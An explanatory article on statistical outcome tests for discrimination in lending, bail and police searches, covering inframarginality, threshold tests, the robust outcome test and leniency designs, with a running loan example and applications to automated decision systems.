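# Outcome tests for discrimination in deployed AI decision systems: what profit-based audits reveal when only approved cases have outcomes

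## How an automated approval system works, and two ways to test it for discrimination

An outcome test is a statistical method for detecting discrimination in decisions such as lending, hiring, bail and police searches. It compares how the decisions turned out for different groups. If borrowers from one group repay their loans more often than borrowers from another, the lender may have held the first group to a higher standard. The idea goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who published *The Economics of Discrimination* in 1957 and restated the argument for bank lending in his *Nobel Lecture* (1993). Auditors now apply the test to software, although Becker was writing about prejudiced people.

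Software already makes many of these decisions. Upstart, a US lending platform, arranged 91 percent of its loans in the third quarter of 2025 with no human involvement on its side, according to company figures in PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves*. Business lending is also becoming more automated. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes banks that let AI tools score companies and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules.

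### One automated loan decision

In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited a US online platform whose software both approves and prices personal loans. Its process serves as a template here. A person applies online, and the system collects its inputs, a mix of traditional and less traditional information about the applicant. The inputs leave out race and gender, which US lending law protects. A model then uses them to compute a score, in this case the predicted probability that the applicant will repay.

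The model is built at an earlier stage. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two algorithms that people tend to treat as one. The "trainer" uses records of past cases to produce the "screener", which scores each new applicant.

Next the system approves the applicant if the score is at or above a cutoff. It then sets an interest rate, which is higher for lower scores because the audited lender aims for a higher return on riskier loans. The applicant accepts or declines the offer. A borrower who accepts makes monthly payments until they repay the loan or default. The recorded outcome is the case's label.

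An applicant denied at the cutoff gets no loan, so the lender's files hold the application and the refusal but no label, meaning no record of repayment or default. This situation is called selective labels, because the decision determines whose outcome can be seen. The name comes from *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues that uses bail as its example. A court learns whether a defendant returns for the hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. Lenders also lack outcomes for a smaller group, the approved applicants who never take the loan. Coots and colleagues had 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, including denials and declined offers, but repayment records only for 79,251 loans that borrowers received in 2019.

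Only approved applicants have repayment outcomes, and they are not a random sample of all applicants. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new decision system come from the system it is supposed to improve on. If the lender trains next year's model on this year's repayments, the training data will also lack outcomes for rejected applicants. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) formalizes this loop, in which the deployed model also determines which labels the decision-maker will observe.

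*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) allows two readings of a denied applicant's label. On the first, the label exists but nobody sees it, because the applicant either would or would not have repaid. On the second, the label comes into being only when the loan is made, so a denied applicant's label has no value. Calling a denied applicant creditworthy assumes the first reading.

### A running example

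Suppose a lender offers only loans of 100. It gains 15 if the borrower repays and loses 85 if not. For an applicant who repays with probability p, the expected profit is 15p − 85(1 − p), which simplifies to 100p − 85, so the lender breaks even at p = 0.85. Two groups of 1,000 people apply.

| Repayment probability p | Expected profit per loan | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
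| 0.95 | 10 | 600 | 200 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 200 | 400 |
| 0.75 | −10 | 200 | 400 |

Unlike the audited platform, this lender charges everyone the same, so its only decision is whether to approve each applicant. We also assume, unless stated otherwise, that the score equals the true p. If the lender cares only about money, it sets its cutoff at 0.85 for everyone and approves 800 people from group A and 600 from group B. The applicants at exactly 0.85 are its marginal cases. The lender expects to break even on them, so refusing them would not change its expected profit.

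### The benchmark test

The benchmark test, the older and simpler of the two, compares how often each group gets a favourable decision, with or without adjustment for other characteristics. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) uses G for the applicant's group, D = 1 for an approval and Y = 1 for a repaid loan. In this notation, the test compares Pr(D = 1 | G) across groups. Auditors of lending software often report the result as an adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by another's.

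In the running example, the approval rates are 80 percent for A and 60 percent for B, a ratio of 0.75. Every applicant faced the same cutoff, so the gap comes entirely from the different mix of applicants in each group. An auditor who compared only people with the same p would find no gap.

In a real audit, the auditor does not know p. Auditors usually adjust for the information on file, such as income, savings and credit score, and treat any remaining gap as suspicious. If the lender saw something the auditor did not, the adjusted gap can overstate or understate discrimination, a problem known as omitted-variable bias.

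Auditing software poses a less familiar problem, which arises when the auditor has complete data. A model that never takes race as an input gives the same score to any two applicants with the same inputs. An auditor who adjusts for every input will therefore find no effect of race, which only confirms what was already known, that the model does not use race directly. Coots and colleagues point out that the lender may still be disfavouring a group, because the model may systematically misestimate that group's risk.

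### Becker's outcome test

Becker thought that studies of approval rates used the wrong procedure. His own starts by defining prejudice as something people pay for. In an encyclopedia article, *Discrimination, Economic*, he measures the intensity of a prejudice by the income a person will give up to avoid dealing with members of a group, whether by employing them, working with them, buying from them or lending to them. He adds that a hatred cannot be very strong if the person who holds it is reluctant to spend anything on it.

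Suppose the lender dislikes dealing with group B and approves applicants from that group only if the expected profit is at least 5. Its cutoff for B is then 0.90, while its cutoff for A stays at 0.85. An applicant from B with p = 0.88 would bring in an average profit of 3, but the lender rejects them and gives up that profit because of its prejudice.

The forgone profit of 3 does not appear in the lender's accounts because the loan was never made. Becker concedes that evidence on forgone profit is typically unavailable, so he proposes looking at the loans the bank did make. A discriminating bank accepts white applicants who are only just profitable and refuses equally profitable black applicants, so its loans to black borrowers should earn more. In the example, the lender with the 0.90 cutoff approves only the 200 strongest applicants from B. Its loans to them earn an average of 10 each and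 95 percent are repaid, compared with 7.5 and 92.5 percent for its 800 loans to A.

The outcome test compares how approved cases from different groups turn out. With repayment as the outcome, it compares the repayment rate among approved applicants, Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1, G), across groups. A higher rate for one group suggests that its members faced a higher cutoff. The test's main attraction is that the auditor doesn't need to know what the lender knew about each applicant. Auditors can also run it despite selective labels, because it uses only approved cases. However, average repayment rates among approved applicants can differ even under a single cutoff if the groups' risk distributions differ above it (the problem of inframarginality).

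If the lender disliked group B enough to require an expected profit of 12 on each loan to its members, it would refuse everyone in the group, including the 200 applicants worth 10 each. It would give up 2,000 in expected profit, the most it could lose in this example, and there would be no loans to group B whose outcomes anyone could compare.

The two tests are more persuasive together, as a study of US car loans shows. In *Racial Discrimination in the Auto Loan Market*, Butler, Mayer and Weston (2021) linked credit bureau records to a federal mortgage database that includes race, covering roughly 79,000 people a year from 2005 to 2017. After adjusting for credit score, income, debts and other factors, they found that approval rates were 1.5 percentage points lower for Black and Hispanic applicants. If lenders had rejected more of these applicants because of weaknesses the researchers could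 not see, minority borrowers should have defaulted more often. They defaulted less, other things equal, and among those with poor credit scores the difference was 2.3 percentage points, even though minority borrowers were paying interest rates 0.7 points higher.

The evidence is limited because it uses defaults as a proxy for profit, the approval figures also reflect whether people accepted the offers they got, and the sample consists of homeowners. The journal version has a more cautious title, *Racial Disparities in the Auto Loan Market* (2023). The same applicants did no worse than others with credit card companies, which make most of their decisions by computer, and Butler and colleagues conclude that human involvement in car lending produced the gap in approvals.

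### Prejudice, statistics and error

A lender may treat two groups differently for quite different reasons, and economists distinguish three.

*Taste-based discrimination*, the case Becker had in mind, occurs when a lender applies a different cutoff to a group out of preference and gives up profit as a result. An example is the lender that knows an applicant from B is worth 3 and still rejects them.

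In *accurate statistical discrimination*, the lender uses group membership to make correct predictions and applies one cutoff to everyone, without disliking either group. Suppose the lender in the example knows only each applicant's group, not their individual p. The average p is 0.89 in group A and 0.83 in group B, so an average loan to A earns 4 and an average loan to B loses 2. The lender therefore approves all of A and none of B. This is the most profitable policy given what the lender knows, but US lending law forbids it. The policy also rejects 200 people in B who would have been excellent borrowers.

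*Mistaken beliefs* also lead to unequal treatment without any dislike, but here the predictions are wrong. Suppose the lender underestimates the repayment probability of every applicant from group B by 0.05. It rates group B applicants with a true probability of 0.85 at 0.80 and refuses them, and it rates those with a true probability of 0.95 at 0.90 and approves them. The lender believes it is holding everyone to 0.85, but it is holding group B to a true probability of 0.90.

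That is the same cutoff the prejudiced lender above uses. The two lenders approve the same people, collect the same repayments and forgo the same profit, so no outcome test can distinguish them. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) proves more generally that when beliefs may be wrong, many combinations of preference and belief fit the same decisions and outcomes. At most, outcome data can sometimes rule out accurate statistical discrimination. Of the economics papers on discrimination it surveys from 1990 to 2018, 62 percent tried to separate taste-based from statistical discrimination, and fewer than 7 percent included mistaken beliefs in the analysis.

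Bohren and colleagues also ran a hiring experiment that showed the difference between prejudice and mistaken beliefs. Participants acting as employers offered lower wages to Americans than to Indians for a question-answering task at which both did equally well. When asked, the employers said they expected Americans to do much worse, and they changed their offers accordingly after seeing the true averages. On the usual reading of outcome data, their original offers would have counted as prejudice against Americans. A lender who is merely mistaken can likewise learn from accurate figures, while a prejudiced one has no reason to change its policy on seeing them.

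This changes what a positive result is likely to mean for an automated system. As Kleinberg and colleagues put it, an algorithm has no preference for discrimination and no ulterior motives; the danger lies with the people who choose the outcome it predicts, its inputs and the cases it learns from. A company could still deliberately set separate cutoffs for two groups. If it has not, and one group's loans earn more, a taste for discrimination explains very little, and a leading explanation is that the score is wrong about that group.

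### When selection is a burden

So far, selection has meant getting something the applicant wants. When it means a search or an investigation, the test is interpreted the opposite way, and a low success rate suggests that the decision-maker selected the group too readily and so discriminated against it. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give the example of police searches. If officers find contraband less often when they search minority drivers than when they search white drivers, they seem to need less suspicion to search a minority driver.

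| Decision | Whose outcome is on record | Result that suggests discrimination against a group |
|---|---|---|
| Loan approval | Borrowers | Its borrowers repay more often |
| Release on bail | Released defendants | Its released defendants miss court less often |
| Police search | Drivers whom officers searched | Searches of its drivers find contraband less often |
| Tax audit | Taxpayers whom the agency audited | Audits of its members find unpaid tax less often |
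| Fraud investigation | Claimants under investigation | Investigations of its members confirm fraud less often |

Becker's accounting still applies to fraud investigations, but a prejudiced insurer loses money by investigating people it should have left alone, whereas a prejudiced lender forgoes profit on people it should have approved. If an investigation costs 20 in staff time and recovers 100 when the claim is false, it breaks even at a fraud probability of 0.20. An insurer that opens files on one group at a probability of 0.10 loses an average of 10 on each of those marginal files. The insurer also has an outcome for each person it investigated needlessly, a case file that reads "no fraud found", but the lender has no outcome for a good borrower it refused.

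Some decisions are not clearly good or bad for the person selected. Medical testing is an example, and it has selective labels too, because a doctor learns the diagnosis only for patients who have been tested. If tests on one group of patients seldom find disease, their doctors have been quick to test them. That could be attentive care or needless procedures, depending on the test, and we can't tell which from hit rates alone.

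## Comparing average outcomes among approved cases

In the running example, a lender that applies one cutoff of 0.85 to everyone makes 800 loans to group A and 600 to group B. Group A repays 92.5 percent of its loans, for an average profit of 7.5 per loan, and group B repays 88.3 percent, for an average profit of 3.3. Because group A's loans turned out better, an auditor who follows Becker's rule will wrongly conclude that the lender held group A to a stricter standard, when both groups faced the same cutoff.

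The error comes from averaging borrowers near the cutoff with those far above it. A small change in the cutoff affects only the applicants near it, who repay at the same rate in both groups, 85 percent. Almost any lender would approve the borrowers far above it, who have a repayment probability of 0.95 and make up three quarters of group A's borrowers but one third of group B's. These safe borrowers are the inframarginal cases after which the problem of inframarginality is named.

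Comparing averages can also get the direction of real discrimination backwards. Suppose the lender favours group A and lends to its members down to a repayment probability of 0.75, losing an average of 10 on each of the weakest loans, while group B still faces a cutoff of 0.85. All 1,000 applicants from A now get loans and 89.0 percent of them repay, slightly more than the 88.3 percent in group B. The auditor would again conclude that the lender had been too strict with A, even though the lender gives A's members loans that it refuses to equally risky people in B.

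In an example from Simoiu and colleagues, the average outcome is the same across a wide range of search thresholds. White drivers have either a 1 percent or a 75 percent chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers either a 1 percent or a 50 percent chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10 percent, whatever their race, so they find contraband in 75 percent of their searches of white drivers and 50 percent of their searches of black drivers. An auditor comparing these rates would see bias against black drivers. But the rates would be the same if officers used any other threshold between 1 and 50 percent for either group, including a much higher one for black drivers.

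### The dispute over mortgage defaults

Economists argued about this problem in the 1990s in the context of mortgage approvals. Berkovec, Canner and colleagues (1994), in *Race, redlining, and residential mortgage loan performance*, studied home loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a US government agency. By Becker's argument, if lenders discriminated, minority borrowers should have defaulted less than similar white borrowers. The study did not find this, and black borrowers defaulted more. Some commentators took this kind of result as evidence that mortgage lenders did not discriminate.

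In 1996 *Cityscape*, a journal of the US housing department, published an exchange on whether that inference was valid. Berkovec, Canner and colleagues (1996) restated Becker's theory as a prediction about "marginally qualified" borrowers, but loan records cover all approved borrowers. Adjusting for the borrower characteristics on file makes the comparison closer but does not restrict it to marginal borrowers.

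The critics had further objections. Galster pointed out that the reasoning assumes that qualified minority applicants cannot get a mortgage elsewhere after a prejudiced lender rejects them. If they can, they return to the pool of borrowers, and market-wide default rates may show little trace of the rejection. Yinger, in *Why Default Rates Cannot Shed Light on Mortgage Discrimination*, listed three more assumptions:

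- Credit weaknesses that the lender cannot see are unrelated to minority status. Otherwise minority borrowers could default more often even after clearing a higher bar.
- White borrowers do not get gentler treatment in foreclosure. If they do, the same missed payments will produce fewer recorded defaults among them.
- A default by a minority borrower costs the lender at least as much as one by a white borrower. If it costs less, a lender could demand more profit from minority loans and still see more of them default.

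Quigley (1996), in *Mortgage Performance and Housing Market Discrimination*, concluded that higher default rates among Black borrowers were no evidence about discriminatory treatment. Berkovec, Canner and colleagues (1996) replied in *Response to Critiques of "Mortgage Discrimination and FHA Loan Performance"*, conceding that loan performance might not settle every question but maintaining that it was a legitimate way to investigate discrimination. Ross, Galster and Yinger (1996), in *Rejoinder to Berkovec, Canner, Gabriel, and Hannan*, answered that the approach was too biased to be a viable test. Brueckner (1996), in *Default Rates and Mortgage Discrimination*, sided with the critics, though he noted the original paper had already acknowledged their points.

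The running example supports the critics. Group B defaults more often than group A whether the lender uses the same cutoff for both groups (11.7 against 7.5 percent) or favours A (11.7 against 11.0 percent). A group's higher default rate is therefore compatible with equal treatment and with discrimination against that group.

In *Discrimination, Competition, and Loan Performance in FHA Mortgage Lending* (1998), Berkovec, Canner and colleagues changed their earlier design by relating loan performance to the concentration of local lending markets. They reasoned that prejudice should be more pronounced where lenders face little competition, while statistical discrimination should not be. This comparison is better because a difference in risk between the groups that is the same in every market can no longer be mistaken for prejudice. However, it requires many markets, and an auditor of one company's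 software has no obvious equivalent.

### Two attempts to repair the test

Knowles, Persico and Todd proposed a way to avoid the inframarginality problem in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (2001). In their model, drivers weigh the benefit of carrying contraband against the risk of a search, and officers weigh the value of a find against the cost of searching. If one type of driver carries contraband more often than others, officers search that type more, and those drivers respond by carrying less. This continues until every driver of a given race has the same probability of carrying contraband, which equals the officers' search threshold. No drivers are then inframarginal, so the average success rate of searches equals the threshold.

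The result depends on drivers responding in this way. Simoiu and colleagues cite the objection that this requires drivers and officers to be rational and every driver to know exactly how likely a search is. In lending, the equivalent assumption is that all applicants in a group have the same probability of repaying. An auditor with access to a lender's scores can check this. If the scores are informative and vary widely within each group, as credit scores do, the assumption fails, and the average repayment rate among approved applicants does not equal the lender's cutoff.

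Simoiu and colleagues instead tried to estimate the cutoffs directly. Their threshold test assumes that an officer who stops a driver judges the probability p that the driver has contraband, searches if p is at or above a cutoff, and then finds contraband with probability p. The cutoff can differ by the driver's race and by police department. Among drivers of one race stopped by one department, p follows a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 described by two numbers, the average and how tightly the values cluster around it. The search rate is the share of the distribution at or above the cutoff, and the success rate, or hit rate, is the average of p over that share.

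This gives three unknowns for each race in each department: the threshold and the two numbers that describe the curve. The records supply only two observations for each, the search rate and the hit rate. With four racial groups and 100 departments, there are 1,200 unknowns and 800 observations. Simoiu and colleagues reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that each curve combines an effect of the driver's race that is the same in every department with an effect of the department that is the same for every race. The curves then need 206 numbers instead of 800, which leaves 606 unknowns including the 400 thresholds. The model also pulls the estimates for departments with little data towards the statewide pattern.

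They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina.

| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated search threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The hit rates for white and black drivers are only three points apart, but the estimated threshold for black drivers is less than half that for white drivers. The estimated thresholds for Asian and white drivers are close, and officers rarely searched Asian drivers. The outcome test still suggests discrimination against Asian drivers, because searches of them succeed less often than searches of white drivers.

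In Raleigh the two methods gave opposite answers. Officers searched black drivers more often than white drivers (4 against 2 percent) and also found contraband on them more often (16 against 13 percent), so the outcome test indicated bias against white drivers. The threshold test indicated bias against black drivers, because it estimated that officers searched them at a 6 percent probability of finding contraband, compared with 9 percent for white drivers. In the fitted model, black drivers were much more likely to have a high probability of carrying contraband, in the range where searches usually succeed. Simoiu and colleagues found some support for this in the records. Stops of black drivers were three times as likely as stops of white drivers to lead to a search based on an officer seeing suspected contraband, and about half of such searches found contraband.

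The threshold test's weakness is that its estimates depend heavily on the assumed curves. Gaebler and Goel, one of whom helped develop the test, write that the estimates are sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone do not determine them. The problem is harder with a single automated lender. There are no departments to compare, so each group has three unknowns and only two observations, and adding more groups does not help.

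### The robust outcome test

The two simple tests can both be wrong at once, as Simoiu and colleagues showed with two hypothetical sets of drivers. In both sets, police search red drivers more often than blue drivers (71 against 64 percent) and find contraband on them less often (39 against 44 percent). In the first set, the search thresholds are 30 percent for red drivers and 35 percent for blue, so police search red drivers too readily, as both tests indicate. In the second, the thresholds are 30 percent for red drivers and 25 percent for blue, so police search blue drivers too readily. The two sets produce the same search and contraband rates despite their different thresholds because the blue group's risk distribution is much more spread out in the second set.

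Gaebler and Goel asked what conditions on the risk distributions would rule out such reversals. Under their robust outcome test, an auditor infers discrimination against a group only if the group has both a lower approval rate and better outcomes among the approved. Any other combination is inconclusive. The test uses raw approval rates, with no adjustment for income, credit score or anything else. Unlike the usual benchmark test, it does not rely on comparing applicants with similar files, so the files do not need to be complete.

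In their notation, R is the probability that an applicant will repay, given everything the lender knows about them, and f₀(r) and f₁(r) describe how R is distributed in groups 0 and 1. The lender approves members of group 0 if R is at least t₀ and members of group 1 if R is at least t₁. The key assumption is the monotone likelihood ratio property, which requires the ratio

f₁(r) / f₀(r)

to move in only one direction, never rising in one place and falling in another, as r increases. There is an equivalent and more intuitive version. Line up all applicants from the riskiest to the safest. Group 1's share of the people at each point, Pr(G = 1 | R = r), must either never fall or never rise along the line. In the running example, group B makes up two thirds of the applicants at 0.75, two thirds at 0.85 and one quarter at 0.95, so the condition holds. It holds for two bell curves if they have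 the same variance, and for two different beta curves if they cross exactly once.

The theorem then says that if

Pr(D = 1 | G = 1) < Pr(D = 1 | G = 0) and

Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = 1) > Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = 0),

with some approvals in both groups, then t₁ > t₀. In words, a group that gets fewer approvals and repays more often must have faced a higher cutoff.

Gaebler and Goel, in *Supporting Information for A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, prove this from two consequences of the likelihood ratio condition. When both groups face the same cutoff, the group with the higher overall repayment probability has at least as high an approval rate, and its approved members repay at least as often. They then suppose that group 1 did not face a higher cutoff (t₁ ≤ t₀) and show that one of the two warning signs must be missing.

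1. Suppose group 1 is the safer group. If both groups faced the cutoff t₀, group 1 would have at least as high an approval rate as group 0. Lowering group 1's cutoff from t₀ to t₁ can only add approvals. Group 1 therefore cannot have the lower approval rate.
2. Suppose group 0 is the safer group. If both groups faced t₀, the approved members of group 0 would repay at least as often as those of group 1. Lowering group 1's cutoff to t₁ lets in riskier applicants, which can only reduce its repayment rate. Group 1 therefore cannot have the higher repayment rate.

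One of these cases must apply, so the two signs cannot appear together without a higher cutoff for group 1. At least one of the two simple tests is always right under this condition. The auditor cannot tell which one, but does not need to if the tests agree.

The same reasoning explains the two sets of hypothetical drivers. The red and blue distributions satisfy the likelihood ratio condition in the first set but not in the second.

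Gaebler and Goel also prove a more general version that covers outcomes measured in money, such as the return on a loan, and decision-makers who apply their cutoffs inconsistently, provided they respond to risk in a similar way for both groups. In a finite sample either gap could be due to chance, so Gaebler and Goel suggest running a one-sided significance test on each and reporting the larger p-value.

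The theorem measures cutoffs in true risk, so a positive result can come from scores that underestimate a group as well as from dislike.

### The test on the running example

The table below shows the results of both tests on the running example under five pairs of cutoffs. The likelihood ratio condition holds in every row because it depends only on the applicants.

| Cutoff for A | Cutoff for B | Approved, A and B | Repaid, A and B | Plain outcome test | Robust outcome test |
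|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 80% and 60% | 92.5% and 88.3% | Against A (wrong) | Inconclusive |
| 0.85 | 0.95 | 80% and 20% | 92.5% and 95.0% | Against B (right) | Against B (right) |
| 0.85 | 0.75 | 80% and 100% | 92.5% and 83.0% | Against A (right) | Against A (right) |
| 0.75 | 0.85 | 100% and 60% | 89.0% and 88.3% | Against A (wrong) | Inconclusive |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 60% and 60% | 95.0% and 88.3% | Against A (right) | Inconclusive |

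With a common cutoff, group A has both the higher repayment rate and the higher approval rate, so the robust test is inconclusive. If the cutoff for group B is instead 0.95, only 20 percent of B's applicants get loans, and 95 percent of those borrowers repay. Group B now has the higher repayment rate and the lower approval rate, so the test correctly indicates discrimination against B.

Because the robust test is cautious, it misses the lender's double standard in the last two rows. Group A is so much safer overall that in one row it keeps the higher repayment rate even though the lender applies a lower standard to it, and in the other it matches group B's approval rate even though the lender applies a higher one. An inconclusive result is therefore no evidence that a lender treats groups equally, and a company that reported it as such would be misusing the test.

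### When one group is easier to predict

The likelihood ratio condition fails when the lender can tell good risks from bad much better in one group than in the other. For example, two new groups, C and D, each have 1,000 applicants and an average repayment probability of 0.85. The lender knows little about the people in C, so it puts 800 of them at 0.85, 100 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.75. It knows a lot about the people in D, so it puts 400 at 0.95, 200 at 0.85 and 400 at 0.75. All these probabilities are accurate given what the lender knows.

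With a common cutoff of 0.85, the lender approves 90 percent of group C and 60 percent of group D, and the repayment rates are 86.1 and 91.7 percent. Group D has a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate, so the robust test finds discrimination against it, although both groups faced the same cutoff. The ratio of D's applicants to C's falls from 4 at 0.75 to one quarter at 0.85, then rises to 4 at 0.95, a pattern the condition rules out. Gaebler and Goel give a similar counterexample with smooth curves, in which a common cutoff of 50 percent leads to approval rates of 50 and 38 percent and repayment rates of 62 and 67 percent.

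This matters for automated lending because R depends on the lender's information as well as on the applicants. A model that has long credit histories for one group and nearly empty files for another could produce this pattern, and the same applicants might satisfy the condition under one model and violate it under another. Gaebler and Goel note that a failure of the condition might also mean a decision-maker is ignoring important information to mask discrimination, as lenders did in redlining, when they refused whole neighbourhoods without looking at individual creditworthiness.

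### How well the condition holds in practice

Gaebler and Goel estimated risk distributions in four settings: loan applications to an online platform, bail decisions in Florida, police searches of pedestrians in New York, and law school admissions. They compared black with white people and Hispanic with white people. In every comparison, one group's share rose or fell fairly steadily with risk, though never perfectly.

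Selective labels weaken this check, at least for loans. The lending model was trained on about 260,000 borrowers whose repayment was on record, and Gaebler and Goel then used it to predict risk for 130,000 later applicants, whether or not they had received a loan. If rejected applicants differ from borrowers in ways the data do not capture, the estimated distributions could be wrong below the cutoff. The robust test itself uses no outcomes for rejected applicants, but an auditor needs some information about those applicants to verify its main assumption.

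Since the condition holds only approximately, Gaebler and Goel ran simulations to test how much the departures mattered. They took the estimated distributions as the truth, assigned every combination of cutoffs to the two groups, and generated decisions and outcomes. When the cutoffs were equal, the robust test was almost always inconclusive, as it should be. When it did find discrimination, it nearly always identified the right group as the target, while the plain outcome test often identified the group that the simulated decision-maker had favoured. The robust test was least useful for law school admissions, where the gap between the groups' overall pass rates was largest, so it could detect only severe discrimination.

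They then applied the test to 2.8 million stops that 56 California police agencies made in 2022. A search is a burden, so the signs are reversed, and the test flags an agency if its officers search a group more often but find contraband in a smaller share of those searches. It flagged 33 agencies for discrimination against black people and 32 for discrimination against Hispanic people, and nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The plain outcome test, by contrast, suggested that about a third of the agencies discriminated against white people relative to black people.

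Gaebler and Goel consider that last result implausible because it conflicts with a large body of earlier research, and they count it against the plain test. Their argument is somewhat persuasive, but it relies on judging a method by whether it gives the expected answer. The simulations are better evidence because the true answer was known. Gaebler and Goel could not check the likelihood ratio condition in California, where officers record many details only when they search, so they use the New York data to argue that it probably holds. The test also takes the pool of stopped people as given, so it cannot detect bias in whom the police stop, just as a test on loan applications cannot detect that a lender discouraged some people from applying.

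### Recent studies of peer review and mortgages

Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, adapted the robust test to a large machine-learning conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations. The organisers publish reviews of both accepted and rejected papers, and many rejected papers later appear elsewhere, so the researchers could follow outcomes for both groups. They examined 10,416 papers with borderline scores from 2019 to 2025. In the two halves of their data, papers without an author from a top-25 institution had acceptance rates 0.5 and 1.6 percentage points lower than other papers with the same reviewer scores.

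Once accepted, those papers did slightly worse, with citation results about 0.07 standard deviations lower, though they should have done better if the organisers had held them to a higher standard. This combination of fewer approvals and worse outcomes is inconclusive, because it also occurred for group B under a common cutoff. Accepted papers from outside Western, rich, democratic countries did better on citations, which would count as discrimination under the plain outcome test. But their acceptance rate at equal scores was, if anything, slightly higher, so the result is again inconclusive under the robust rule.

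Ibrahim and colleagues do not think the result clears the decision-makers of discrimination. The penalty for lacking a prestigious author was 3.4 points for papers that had appeared online before the decision, which made their authors identifiable, and 0.2 points for the rest. This pattern would fit decision-makers using an author's institution to predict a paper's quality. If they predicted accurately, this would be accurate statistical discrimination, which no test for unequal cutoffs would detect. Citations are also a doubtful outcome, because papers from famous institutions attract them regardless of quality, which could hide a higher bar for everyone else. The study also departs from the theorem by adjusting acceptance rates for reviewer scores and using later success as a stand-in for whatever the decision-makers valued. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the design as inspired by the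 robust test.

*Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market* (Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues, 2025), a Philadelphia Fed study, returns to the question of the 1990s with far more data. It links applications to the repayment records of 39.3 million loans. Within two years, 8.3 percent of black borrowers had fallen at least 90 days behind, compared with 2.3 percent of white borrowers. In every state, black applicants had a higher denial rate and black borrowers a higher default rate. The study does not use the robust test, but the test would be inconclusive here because the group with the lower approval rate also has worse outcomes. The raw rates therefore still cannot settle the argument between Berkovec and his critics.

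Elzayn and colleagues treat the default gap as a measure of inequality rather than lending standards because of inframarginality. To compare standards, they look for marginal borrowers, people who appear to have submitted two nearly identical applications and had one approved and one denied. Among these borrowers, black borrowers defaulted more often than white ones, which is not what a stricter standard for black applicants would produce. Yet among people who applied more than once and repaid, black applicants were 6 percentage points less likely to have had all their applications approved.

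## Finding the marginal case when people decide

A marginal outcome test compares outcomes only among marginal cases, so borrowers far above the cutoff cannot distort it. Those cases are hard to find because most records lack the near-identical pairs of applications that Elzayn and colleagues used. When a loan officer or a judge decides, the file records only a yes or a no, not how that person ranked the cases. Economists work around this by comparing decision-makers who differ in how readily they say yes.

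### Lenient and strict decision-makers

Suppose the lender in the running example employs two loan officers instead of a model. Applications go to them at random, and each officer receives 1,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. The strict officer approves only applicants with a repayment probability of 0.95. The lenient officer approves everyone at 0.85 or above. The auditor knows which officer handled each application, what the officer decided and whether the borrower repaid, but not the officers' cutoffs or anyone's repayment probability.

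| Group | Strict officer: approved, repaid | Lenient officer: approved, repaid | Extra approvals | Extra repayments | Repayment rate of the extra borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600, 570 | 800, 740 | 200 | 170 | 85% |
| B | 200, 190 | 600, 530 | 400 | 340 | 85% |

The calculation has three steps.

1. Random assignment means that the two officers' applicants are alike, so the lenient officer's 200 extra approvals in group A are people whom the strict officer would have refused.
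2. The 170 extra repayments must have come from those 200 people, which gives a repayment rate of 85 percent.
3. The same division for group B also gives 85 percent, so the lenient officer held both groups to the same standard.

The lenient officer's average repayment rates would again have wrongly suggested that group A was held to a stricter standard. The auditor doesn't know which of the 800 borrowers are the extra 200, but the test doesn't require that information.

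With more than two decision-makers, the calculation becomes a regression. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a guide to the method, describes the estimate as the covariance of leniency with the outcome divided by the covariance of leniency with the decision. With two officers, this gives the same result as the division above. When many officers each handle few cases, the decision in a case affects the measured leniency of the officer who made it, which biases the estimate. For each case, researchers therefore usually measure the officer's leniency from that officer's other cases.

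The design relies on three assumptions. Applicants must be assigned to officers as good as randomly. Officers must affect the outcome only through their decisions, which would be false if lenient officers also helped their borrowers catch up on late payments. Finally, the lenient officer must approve everyone the strict officer approves, a condition called monotonicity. It fails if the strict officer is better at spotting good risks and approves some people whom the lenient officer turns down.

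Even then, the two officers' cutoffs may be too far apart. Suppose the strict officer's cutoff is 0.95 and the lenient officer's is 0.75 for both groups C and D from the previous section, where the lender knew little about C and a lot about D. The extra borrowers the lenient officer approves in C are mostly people at 0.85, and 83.9 percent of the extra borrowers repay. In D they are mostly people at 0.75, and 78.3 percent repay. The gap of 5.6 points arises because the extra borrowers include people well above the lenient officer's cutoff, though it could be mistaken for a double standard. This is a smaller version of the inframarginality problem, and it shrinks when there are many decision-makers with closely spaced approval rates.

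Gaebler and Goel call the approach statistically compelling but point out that it works only where assignment is plausibly random and the records identify individual decision-makers. If a lender runs every application through one model, there is no second, more lenient decision-maker to compare it with.

### Marginal treatment effects

Most of this research concerns bail, where the outcome measured is a bad one, such as a new arrest. If marginal white defendants are rearrested more often than marginal Black defendants, the judge accepted more risk from white defendants.

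All defendants of one race can be ranked from the person a judge is most willing to release to the person she is least willing to release, with m as the position in the ranking, from 0 to 1. A judge who releases 70 percent of them releases everyone up to m = 0.70, and the person at that point is marginal. The marginal treatment effect at m is the average effect of release on the outcome for people at that position. Plotting these effects against m gives a curve for each race.

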